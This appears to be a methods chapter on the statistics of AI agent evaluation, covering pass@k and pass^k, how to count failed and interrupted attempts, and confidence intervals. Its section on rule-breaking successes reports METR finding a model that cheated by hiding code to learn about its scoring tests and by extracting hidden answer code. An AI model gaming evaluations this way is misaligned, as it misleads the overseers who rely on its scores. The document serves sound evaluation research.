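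A perfect record does not establish a success probability of one, since an agent with a 90% chance of success will sometimes succeed ten times in a row. Its true pass^5 would be 59%, but the estimate would be 100%. A single failure in the ten attempts would have lowered that estimate to 50%. Even an agent with only a 74% chance would produce a perfect record about one time in 20, and its pass^5 would be 22%. (A Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a starting assumption about *p*, can avoid the claim of certainty.)

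Twenty perfect records are stronger evidence than one, but they don't rule out occasional failure. If the agent had a 99% chance of success on each attempt at those 20 tasks, it would have a 13% chance of succeeding in all 200 attempts. Pass^5 on those tasks would then be 95% and pass^20 would be 82%, so the difference between a 99% and a 100% success rate matters more as *k* grows.

### Estimating beyond the number of attempts

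The counting estimators work only up to *k* = *n*, because you can't pick 20 attempts from ten. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that an evaluator with ten attempts per task generally can't work out pass@20, however many tasks they add.

An invented example illustrates the problem. In one population, half the tasks have a 25% chance of success and half have a 75% chance. In another, a fifth of the tasks are impossible and the rest have a 62.5% chance. If an agent makes two attempts at each task, both populations produce no successes on 31.25% of tasks, one success on 37.5% and two on 31.25%. Two attempts per task therefore can't distinguish the populations, even with a million tasks. Yet pass@10 is 97.2% in the first population and 80.0% in the second.

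Running *n* attempts per task gives the proportion of tasks with each number of successes from 0 to *n*. Singh and Singh show that these proportions contain the same information as the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*ⁿ. When *k* exceeds *n*, pass@k and pass^k (the average of *p*ᵏ) depend on averages of higher powers, which can differ between populations whose lower averages are all the same. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first *n* averages more precise, but estimating higher ones requires more attempts per task. So although the usual advice is to spend a budget on tasks first, estimating pass@k without further assumptions requires at least *k* attempts per task.

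The theorem assumes that tasks are random draws from a population and that attempts at a task are independent given its success probability. It also has exceptions. For example, if every task in the population had either two successes or none in two attempts, every success probability would have to be 0 or 1, and pass@k would be known for every *k*. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed list of named tasks, because each task's attempts help to estimate its own success probability. But ten attempts with no successes provide little evidence about whether a task's success probability is 0 or 0.01.

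Singh and Singh checked how much this matters using a public data set from Brown and colleagues, which contains 10,000 attempts by language models at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. These problems are simpler than agent tasks. Singh and Singh treated the observed success rates as the true rates, imagined an evaluator with unlimited similar problems but only 16 or 64 attempts at each, and calculated every value of pass@1000 that would fit the evaluator's results.

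| Problems and model | pass@1000 from the full data | Range that fits 16 attempts | Range that fits 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

Singh and Singh emphasise the failure rate, the chance that all 1,000 attempts fail. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the highest failure rate consistent with the results of 16 attempts is more than 2,600 times the lowest. That ratio matters if a rare failure would be a disaster, but the range of pass@1000 is only about eight points wide. The narrow ranges at 64 attempts are also encouraging, although they may not be as narrow on other benchmarks. On GSM8K the range is narrow because nearly all the remaining failure comes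 from a single problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. In an artificial test, Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks, and the width of the range at 16 attempts still varied by a factor of 28.

These ranges don't include the uncertainty from having few tasks. Singh and Singh calculate only one interval with guaranteed 95% coverage for Llama-3-8B, and with 128 MATH problems and 16 attempts at each, it typically runs from about 58% to almost 100%. It is conservative by design because it uses only the share of problems with no successes.

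### The case for a forecast

Evaluators who can't run 1,000 attempts per task can still estimate pass@k by assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities across tasks. They often use the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, each defined by two numbers. They find the two numbers that best fit the observed successes, then calculate pass@k from the curve. They can also assume a power law, in which the failure rate falls in proportion to *k* raised to a negative power. This holds for large *k* if the share of tasks with a success probability below *x* shrinks as a power of *x* near zero.

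The argument for doing this is reasonable. The extremes of Singh and Singh's ranges come from populations in which tasks have only a few distinct success probabilities, and the probabilities of real tasks probably vary more smoothly. An evaluator can also test a forecast by fitting the curve to some of the attempts and checking whether it predicts the results at a larger *k*.

The weakness is that the forecast depends on the assumed distribution where data are lacking. In the invented case with two populations, the beta distribution fits both sets of results perfectly and gives a pass@10 forecast of 94.4% for each. That is close to the true value for the first population but 14 percentage points too high for the second, which contains impossible tasks that a smooth curve does not account for.

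On the real data, Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the results they would expect from 64 attempts per problem. For the two models on MATH, the forecasts of pass@1000 were 91.3% and 95.7%, compared with reference values of 93.4% and 97.0%. On CodeContests, the forecast was 27.7% and the reference value was 31.9%. These reference values differ slightly from those in the table because they allow for a small chance of success on problems that the model never solved. On GSM8K, the forecast was within about 0.2 percentage points, but it implied a failure rate of 0.001% instead of 0.2%. Such forecasts may be good enough for planning a computing budget, but a claim that failure is extremely rare needs more support. Singh and Singh recommend reporting a forecast separately from direct estimates, along with its assumptions, the range that the data allow without those assumptions, and a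 test on held-out attempts.

### How often agents repeat a success

Published results show large gaps between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a scaffold called Agent S3 ten times on each OSWorld task. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. On Thinkingbox, where each model made 20 attempts per task from a freshly restored database, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and all 20 times on 10.9%.

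The table compares pass^k with what it would be if every task had the same chance of success.

| Model | Benchmark | pass@1 | *k* | pass^k with equal chances | Observed pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 70.2% | 3 | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | OSWorld | 57.6% | 3 | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 50.8% | 3 | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox | 66.5% | 20 | 0.03% | 47.5% |
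| Kimi-K3 | Thinkingbox | 57.4% | 20 | below 0.01% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinkingbox | 51.7% | 20 | below 0.01% | 10.9% |

All six models are much more consistent than they would be if their average success rate applied to every task, because each nearly always succeeds on many tasks. Comparing pass^3 on one benchmark with pass^20 on another would be misleading, since pass^k cannot rise as *k* grows.

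Models with similar success rates can differ greatly in consistency. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeeded in 58.3% and 57.4% of attempts on Thinkingbox. Li and colleagues' published standard errors, calculated across tasks, imply an outcome consistency of about 0.86 for Astra and 0.51 for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 also had nearly equal success rates, with implied values of about 0.85 and 0.63. The high values for Astra and Opus 5 partly reflect tasks they failed every time.

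Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. Across attempts, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

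Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Smaller models may also score well because outcome consistency counts failing a task every time as consistent, while pass^k gives no credit for it. The two measures can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders, and pass^k matters more when choosing an agent to work unsupervised.

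Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to make success more repeatable. Removing the randomness in the model's choice of words raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Clearer instructions helped more consistently, raising pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then gave each model a plan based on its earlier successes and failures at the same task, and revised the plan once. GPT-5's pass^3 rose further, to 65.1%, but Claude's fell slightly, to 66.2%.

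## Accounting for every attempt

So far, the invented agent's 400 attempts have been divided only into 310 successes and 90 failures. The failures may include attempts where the agent credited the wrong customer, attempts where it refused a reasonable request, and attempts where the network went down before it could do anything. Whether all of these belong in the success rate depends on what the rate is meant to estimate, and evaluators can't decide which to count until they know how every attempt ended.

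### From launch to score

A good safeguard is a table that lists every attempt exactly once. Evaluators give each attempt an identifier at launch, so that attempts that produce no result are still listed, and they record why each one stopped. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends storing this reason along with the duration, the length of the interaction and the version of the configuration or prompt.

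| Tasks | Launched | Success | Wrong result | Refusal | Timeout | Infrastructure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 never solved | 40 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 solved 5 times in 10 | 60 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 solved 8 times in 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 always solved | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 40** | **400** | **310** | **50** | **12** | **16** | **12** |

The endings in each row add up to the number of attempts launched. If the total had been 397 instead of 400, someone would have to find out what happened to the three missing attempts.

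The recorded reason can also be wrong. The FDA guideline on clinical trials, E9(R1), gives the example of a patient recorded as lost to follow-up who actually stopped taking the drug because it wasn't working. Similarly, a log may show a server error that the agent caused by filling the server's disk.

### Seven ways an attempt can end

Apart from an honest success, an attempt can end in at least seven ways.

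| Ending | What happened | Would it also occur in use? | Does the cause depend on the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | The agent finished, but the required outcome is absent | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | The agent, or a safety filter around it, declined the task | Usually | Yes |
| Timeout | The attempt reached its limit on time, steps, tokens or money | Yes, if users have similar limits | Usually, though a slow server can contribute |
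| Agent crash | The agent's own software stopped working | Yes | Yes |
| Infrastructure error | Equipment or services outside the agent failed | Sometimes | Often not, but it can |
| Scorer failure | The attempt finished, but the scorer gave no verdict | No | Sometimes, if unusual output confuses the scorer |
| Rule-breaking success | The scorer passed the attempt, but the agent used a forbidden method or exploited a fault | Sometimes | Yes |

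A deployment success rate has to include any event that would also occur in use. For example, a customer whose refund never arrives is affected the same way whether the agent or its network connection failed.

When evaluators consider leaving out attempts that ended early, it matters why they ended. If a power cut ends ten attempts at random, the rest are still a fair sample of what the agent does. But if the agent tends to crash on requests that confuse it, leaving out the crashes removes some of its worst attempts.

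Events are hard to classify when the agent helps to cause them but they would not occur in use, such as running out of memory in a container smaller than any customer's machine. Counting them as failures penalises the agent for a limit that customers don't have, and leaving them out favours agents that use a lot of memory. It is better to correct the limit and repeat every attempt at the affected tasks, for every agent in the comparison.

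Logs often don't show whether the agent contributed to an infrastructure error, but the way errors are spread across tasks can help. In the invented example, all 12 errors occurred on six tasks that had only 60 of the 400 attempts. If errors occurred at random across attempts, the chance of this would be less than one in a billion. So something about those tasks must contribute, perhaps a tool that only they use. The agent may still not be at fault, but evaluators should check whether it was sending that tool too many requests.

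Another check is to compare the error counts of agents that ran on the same machines in an interleaved order. Suppose one agent had 12 errors and the other had 2. If both were equally prone to errors, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

### Count the event, ignore it or remove it

The FDA guideline describes several strategies for handling events that affect the outcome of a treatment, and researchers can use different strategies for different events. Three of these strategies apply readily to agents.

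In a composite strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. A patient who stops taking a drug because of its side effects counts as a treatment failure. Similarly, evaluators can count every timeout as a failure, even if the agent issued the correct refund before time ran out.

In a treatment policy strategy, researchers ignore the event and use whatever outcome they observe. The scorer would examine the order database at the time limit, and an attempt that had already issued the refund would pass. This strategy can't be used when there is no outcome to observe, such as the blood pressure of a patient who has died or the contents of a database that disappeared with its server.

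Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what the outcome would have been without the event. Evaluators of an agent can estimate this by repeating the attempt or by using other attempts at the same task. The guideline requires researchers to define the scenario precisely and justify it. For example, "without the time limit" might mean an hour instead of ten minutes, or no limit at all, and an agent that knows it has longer may work differently.

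Ignoring an event is different from leaving out the attempt in which it occurred. Leaving out the attempt is a crude form of the hypothetical strategy, because it assumes that without the event the attempt would have gone like the ones that remain.

The guideline also separates these events from missing data. If a patient withdraws from a study, the researchers may never collect the patient's outcome. A scorer failure is usually a missing-data problem too. The agent has finished and the database is in its final state, so evaluators who saved that state can rerun the scorer without a new attempt.

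For the invented agent, evaluators could sensibly count refusals and timeouts as failures and use the hypothetical strategy for the 12 infrastructure errors. This fits an estimand in which they replace any attempt that an outage cuts off. The 77.5% figure instead describes the agent together with the equipment it ran on.

### The effect on the invented score

| Rule | Every attempt weighted equally | Every task weighted equally |
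|---|---|---|
| Count all 400 attempts | 310/400 = 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Leave out infrastructure errors | 310/388 = 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Keep only completed attempts | 310/360 = 86.1% | 79.4% |

When evaluators leave out the 12 errors, each of the six affected tasks has five successes in eight attempts, or 62.5%. Averaging the success rates of all tasks gives 79.4%. Dividing all successes by all remaining attempts gives a higher figure, 79.9%, because the six affected tasks are harder than average and have fewer attempts, so they count for less.

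The 86.1% has the same problem on a larger scale, because it also leaves out refusals and timeouts. All 28 of these fell on the four tasks that the agent never solved, so leaving them out reduces those tasks' share of the attempts from 10% to 3.3%. Suppose another agent had the same 310 successes and 12 errors, but gave a wrong answer wherever this one refused or timed out. Its success rate on completed attempts would be 79.9%, six points lower, even though both agents had the same number of successes.

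The FDA guideline has a similar warning about comparing only the patients who stayed on each treatment. People who can tolerate one drug may differ from those who can tolerate the other, so the comparison mixes the drugs' effects with differences between the patients.

Weighting tasks equally keeps the figure at 79.4%, but only because each unsolved task has three wrong results. If all 40 attempts at those tasks had ended in refusals or timeouts, the tasks would have no completed attempts and would drop out of the average. The success rate over the other 36 tasks would be 88.2%.

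### Bounds on missing outcomes

The 79.4% is based on the assumption that the 12 interrupted attempts would have succeeded as often as the others at the same tasks. Evaluators can see how much this assumption matters by calculating the score at both extremes. If all 12 would have failed, the score is 310/400, or 77.5%. If all 12 would have succeeded, it is 322/400, or 80.5%. The score without errors must lie between these bounds, whatever caused the errors. The bounds cover only uncertainty about the missing outcomes, so the standard error is still needed to show sampling uncertainty.

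There may be evidence about where the true figure lies between the bounds. When Anthropic tested different hardware limits, most of the attempts that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway. If the same were true of the attempts with errors in this invented example, the true figure would be closer to 77.5% than to 80.5%, and 79.4% would be somewhat too high.

Suppose a company will use the agent only if it scores at least 80%. To reach that score, at least 10 of the 12 missing attempts would have to be successes. If each had a 62.5% chance of success, that would happen about 11% of the time. This is a simple tipping-point analysis, which the guideline suggests for checking how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes.

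The bounds on the difference between two agents are wider than the bounds on either agent alone, because both agents have missing outcomes. If a second agent had 320 successes and 20 errors in 400 attempts, its success rate would be between 80% and 85%. It could be anywhere from 0.5 percentage points worse than the first agent to 7.5 points better.

Counting errors as failures can also lower pass^k much more than the success rate. Suppose the 12 errors had instead replaced one success on each of 12 tasks that the agent otherwise always solved. Each of those tasks would have nine successes in ten attempts, which halves its estimated pass^5. The benchmark's pass^5 would fall by 15 percentage points, while its success rate would fall by only three. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent succeeds every time therefore has to be especially careful about rare infrastructure errors.

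### Refusals

In the invented example, the scoring rule requires the agent to resolve every request, so all 12 refusals are failures. In a different task, a customer might ask for a refund to a stranger's card. The agent should refuse that request, so an attempt that issues the refund is a failure. Benchmark authors need to decide for each task whether a refusal is a failure, since one rule for all refusals would misjudge one of these two cases.

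A refusal may also come from a safety measure that works as intended but blocks a harmless task. Someone who wants to know what customers will experience should count it as a failure, because customers will meet the same filter. But attackers may find a way around the filter, so for someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, counting refusals as failures would understate what the model can do. Leaving them out could remove the most dangerous tasks altogether. The direct solution is to test a version without the safety measure. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the research organisation METR (2026) received both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards.

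Refusals also differ from other failures in their consequences. If an agent declines a refund dispute and passes it to a human, the company loses some time, while a credit to the wrong customer may be hard to recover. A report could therefore give the invented agent's results as 77.5% successes, 3% refusals and 19.5% other failures, so that readers who consider a refusal less serious than a wrong refund can take that into account.

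### What evaluation software does by default

Evaluators who don't choose rules for these events get the ones built into their software. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), stops the whole evaluation at the first error unless the user changes the setting. According to AISI's *Handling Errors*, users can allow a set number or share of errors, such as 10% of attempts, and the affected attempts then receive no score. Users can also choose to score these attempts on whatever state the agent had reached, which amounts to a treatment policy strategy.

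When a provider's content filter causes a refusal, Inspect by default continues and scores whatever the agent produced. If users switch on a setting that treats refusals as errors instead, the same refusals may receive no score. Two evaluators using the same software could therefore get different success rates from identical agent behaviour.

UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that an attempt stops when it reaches a limit on time, messages, tokens or cost, but the software still scores it, nearly always as incorrect. Users can also limit working time, which excludes waits for busy servers, to help distinguish a slow agent from a slow network. The software can undercount working time, so UK AISI advises setting an ordinary time limit too.

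Inspect also distinguishes bad answers from failed scoring. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* explains that an empty answer or one without the required pattern counts as incorrect, and Inspect records the reason for each. But if a language model acts as the scorer and returns no readable verdict, UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* shows how to mark the attempt as unscored, which excludes it from the success rate. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats such a scorer as part of the measuring instrument, and its failure as a missing measurement.

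Inspect calculates how much of a benchmark was scored, but it does so only after combining the repeated attempts at each task. A task with one scored attempt out of ten would apparently still count as scored, so evaluators still need their own table of attempts.

MASEval, another package for running agent benchmarks, separates errors by their source. Its *Exception Handling* gives the example of an agent that sends a correct request to a database, but the connection times out. Without separate categories, this would look like the agent's mistake. When the agent causes the error, for instance by passing the wrong type of value to a tool, the attempt stays in the score by default.

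Such distinctions can affect a ranking. In *SpatialBench*, a set of biological data problems from Workman and colleagues, 119 attempts reached the 100-step limit, all by two Grok models, and all failed. Those models also averaged about seven formatting errors per attempt. The researchers checked by hand and concluded that the models were at fault, not the instructions or the infrastructure.

Those attempts counted as failures, and the two models together succeeded in 23.7% of their attempts. Leaving out the 119 timeouts would have raised this to 27.5%, about the same as GPT-5.1's 27.4%. That would have been a mistake, because the agents caused the timeouts themselves.

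### Repeating only the failures

Suppose the evaluators of the invented agent suspect bad luck and repeat each of the 90 failures once, keeping the new result. If the observed success rates are the true ones, the 30 repeats on the six tasks with a 50% rate should produce 15 successes, the 20 repeats on the ten tasks with an 80% rate should produce 16, and the 40 repeats on the unsolved tasks should produce none. The expected total is then 341 successes out of 400, or about 85%, even though the agent is no better than before. If the evaluators kept repeating each failed attempt until it succeeded, the score would approach 90%.

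The mistake is rerunning only the failed attempts, which can raise the score but not lower it. The 85% is roughly the agent's pass@2, so it would be the right figure for a user who could recognise every failure and try again. Repeating all 400 attempts and pooling the results would leave the expected score at 77.5%.

Repeating only the 12 infrastructure errors is more defensible. If an error is equally likely whether the attempt was going well or badly, each replacement has a 62.5% chance of success. The 12 replacements should then produce 7.5 successes on average and a score of 79.4%, the same score as when the errors are left out and tasks are weighted equally.

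That condition can fail without anyone noticing, because software often retries automatically after an error. UK AISI warns that a bug in the agent may affect only certain kinds of input, which would then get extra chances to succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 50% of the time, gives a wrong result 20% of the time and crashes 30% of the time because of its own bug, one automatic retry after each crash raises its success rate to 65%. That figure is correct if the finished product also retries after a crash, because the retry rule is then part of the configuration. Otherwise, customers will get a 50% success rate.

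UK AISI recommends checking whether the results of retried attempts differ significantly from the rest. Inspect makes this possible by keeping the original errors on record. The comparison should be between attempts at the same task, because errors may be more common on hard tasks, and a difference across tasks therefore doesn't prove that the retries caused a bias.

Evaluators can also end up repeating attempts selectively even when they check the logs honestly. They tend to look for faults in the environment when an agent fails, but seldom when it succeeds. They are therefore more likely to notice a broken connection that stopped one agent than a leftover file that gave another the answer. Checking a random sample of successes with the same care reduces this bias. If evaluators find a fault in a task's environment, they should repeat every attempt at that task, including the successful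 ones.

### Successes that break the rules

Examining successes may reveal that the agent cheated. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

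METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours.

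The errors in the invented example could move the score by only three percentage points, but here the result changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating attempts are treated. METR explains that excluding these attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The unsolved tasks in the invented example would also drop out of the data if they had no completed attempts.

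Counting cheating as failure may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that it always could have, which is implausible. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success in both the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

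METR's standard rule is right for a claim about completing tasks as instructed, because breaking the instructions is a failure. To find out what the model could do without cheating, evaluators would have to fix the faults and repeat the affected tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so changing the instructions might change the result.

Some rule-breaking harms people without helping the agent pass. For example, an agent may book the right flight but expose the customer's personal details. *Methodology*, a page from Princeton's project on agent reliability, describes a separate safety score for such violations, based on how many tasks have them and how severe they are. The project leaves this score out of its overall measure of reliability. A separate score keeps the violations visible, but someone deciding whether to use the agent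 also needs to know how many of its successes included a violation.

In the same project's tests with injected faults, a failed tool call is part of the task's conditions, so removing the affected attempts would remove what the researchers want to measure.

### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator could give a reason for publishing any of four figures for the invented agent: 77.5%, 79.4%, 79.9% or 86.1%. Choosing after seeing them lets the evaluator favour a preferred agent without altering any data. The FDA guideline therefore calls for researchers to specify the estimand, the main analysis and the checks on its assumptions in the trial's protocol.

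For an agent evaluation, the rules to write down before the first attempt include:

- how each kind of ending counts in the main figure
- what evidence in the logs shows that an error came from the infrastructure, and who decides
- which errors justify repeating an attempt, and how many times
- how many errors make the whole evaluation invalid
- which alternative calculations will accompany the main figure

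The person who classifies the errors should not know which agent produced them or how the classification would affect the score. A limit on errors is useful because an outage can otherwise remove a large part of a benchmark. By default, Inspect repeats attempts that a crash leaves unfinished. Users can have it close them as errors instead, and can limit how many it closes so that a provider's outage doesn't turn most of the evaluation into errors.

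Under the guideline, researchers report how many events of each kind occurred in each treatment group, and when. These times are also useful in reports on agents, because 12 errors within five minutes suggest an outage, while 12 spread over a week suggest a problem with the tasks or the agent.

Evaluators will sometimes discover a kind of cheating or error halfway through that their rules don't cover. The guideline lets researchers amend the protocol, but they have to explain how the change affects what they are estimating. They also have to state which analyses they planned, which they added before they knew who had received which treatment, and which they added afterwards. Evaluators can be similarly open about a rule change by publishing the results under both the original rule and the new one.

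## Choosing an interval for the decision

After evaluators settle the estimand and the rules for counting attempts, they have to choose an interval. The choice depends on whether the result will be used to describe an agent, decide whether to release it, rule out a disaster or choose between agents.

### Describing one agent

The simplest case is a single task with *s* successes in *n* attempts. Evaluators can choose among at least five methods:

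- The normal interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that estimates follow a bell curve and that the data give a good standard error.
- The Wilson interval tests each candidate probability *p* using the standard error that *p* itself implies. It includes every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval replaces the bell curve with exact probabilities. It includes every *p* that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one, and at least a 2.5% chance of one as low.
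- The bootstrap resamples the recorded attempts many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates.
- A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about *p* before the data, called a prior. If every value of *p* was equally plausible, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

| Method | 8 successes in 10 attempts | 10 successes in 10 attempts |
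|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55.2% to 104.8% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 50% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49.0% to 94.3% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 44.4% to 97.5% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 48.2% to 94.0% | 71.5% to 99.8% |

The normal interval can extend past 100%, and it has zero width when every attempt succeeds. The bootstrap interval also has zero width in that case, because resampling ten successes can only give ten successes.

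Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 data sets for each rate with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their target coverage. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the target at every size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

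The normal interval's coverage falls short partly because the interval has no width when the score is zero or perfect, so it misses any true rate between 0 and 1. When true rates are spread evenly over that range, every score from 0 to *n* is equally likely. With ten questions, two of the 11 possible scores are zero or perfect, so average coverage can't exceed 82%.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because its prior was the same uniform distribution used to generate the data, which guarantees the right coverage on average. But Bowyer and colleagues also tested data from models that usually do well or usually do badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals.

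Miller recommends normal intervals for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that these intervals work with thousands of questions, but decline to name a safe minimum and argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large data sets. Many agent benchmarks have between 20 and 500 tasks, so the alternatives are the safer choice.

### When each task has several attempts

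The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals all assume independent attempts with the same chance of success. They suit ten attempts at one task, or one attempt at each of many separately drawn tasks. For the invented agent's 310 successes in 400 attempts, the Wilson interval is 73.2% to 81.3%, which is far too narrow for a claim about a task population. A better formula for a proportion would not fix this, because the calculation would still treat attempts rather than tasks as the independent units.

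To estimate the average success rate across a population of tasks, evaluators can treat each task's success rate as one observation. The interval is then 77.5% plus or minus 2.02 × 5.0 points, or 67.4% to 87.6%. The multiplier 2.02 comes from the *t* distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. It replaces the normal distribution's 1.96 because the standard error is estimated from only 40 tasks. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, each with its ten attempts, gives about 67% to 87%.

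If the eight families are treated as a sample from a population of families, the multiplier rises to 2.36 and the interval runs from 50.4% to 104.6%, which is above the possible maximum. A rough fix from survey statistics is to use the Wilson formula with the number of independent attempts that would give the same standard error, about 13 here. That gives 51% to 92%, but it ignores the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from only eight families.

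Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups, which have the same mathematical structure as attempts grouped by task. With little data, even intervals based on the clustered standard error had poor coverage. The only method with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success probability and estimates how much those probabilities vary. The simulation again drew its data from the same model, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Evaluators with a few dozen tasks should consider such a model and check whether other reasonable priors change the answer. With hundreds of independent tasks, the simpler intervals will usually be close enough.

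### Mixed models

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) analyses several agents and all their tasks together. In its simplest form,

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = α + βᵢ + *u*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s chance of success on task *j*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The agent effect βᵢ raises or lowers the agent's odds on every task, and the task effect *u*ⱼ does the same for every agent on that task. The model treats the task effects as random draws from a bell curve, and this is how it represents a task population.

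Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to results from 22 language models, and NIST's summary compares the methods on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions. The intervals for these estimates were widest for simple averages, narrower when evaluators also averaged repeated answers to each question, and narrowest for the GLMM. For accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, simple averages gave intervals much wider than necessary.

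Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers had little connection with the estimated difficulty. Two sets of reasoning questions, one of word problems about tables and one about logical validity, both had average scores of about 83%. Results on the table problems varied more from one question to another, but were more consistent on the same question, than results on the logical validity questions.

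This precision depends on assumptions that could be wrong. The second invented agent is better than the first only in family A, but the simple GLMM has only one effect per agent, so it would spread that improvement across both families. Analysts can add effects for particular combinations of agent and task, but they need repeated attempts to estimate those effects well.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape, for example if a few tasks are impossible. NIST acknowledges the extra assumptions and notes that analysts can check some of them against the data.

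An agent's chance of success on a typical task differs from its average chance over all tasks. If α + βᵢ is 2 and the task effects have a standard deviation of 3, the agent has an 88% chance on a task with an average effect, but its success rate over the population of tasks is about 72%. Evaluators should report the population rate alongside the ordinary average of task success rates. A large gap between that rate and the ordinary average would be a reason to doubt the model.

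### Is the success rate above 70%?

Suppose a company will release the invented agent only if the evidence shows that its success rate is above 70%. The company needs only a lower limit, because a higher success rate than expected would not be a problem. A one-sided 95% lower limit lies above the true rate in at most about 5% of repetitions of the evaluation.

| What the claim covers | Standard error | Multiplier | Lower limit |
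|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly these 40 tasks | 1.5 points | 1.645 | 75.1% |
| A population of tasks like these | 5.0 points | 1.685 | 69.1% |
| A population of families like these | 11.5 points | 1.895 | 55.8% |

The agent passes if the company cares only about these 40 tasks, narrowly fails if it cares about a population of similar tasks, and fails by a wide margin if it cares about new task families. The company therefore has to choose the estimand before it sees the limits. If its customers will make kinds of requests that aren't in the benchmark, the 75.1% is irrelevant to its decision.

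Failing this test does not show that the success rate is below 70%. If the true success rate across the task population were 77.5%, an evaluation of this size would have only about a 43% chance of giving a lower limit above 70%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 110 tasks with ten attempts each.

The rule also requires a company to show that an agent is reliable enough before releasing it. The company could instead block a release only when the upper limit falls below 70%, but that would let through many agents it had barely tested. Using the lower limit makes more sense when a bad release would do more harm than a delay.

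### When no severe failure has occurred

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 30 tasks and never credits the wrong customer. The observed rate of this severe failure is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual upper limit is the rate above which seeing no such failures would be too unlikely.

If all 300 attempts were independent and had the same failure rate *f*, the chance of no failures would be (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

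*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%

This is the source of the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a failure.

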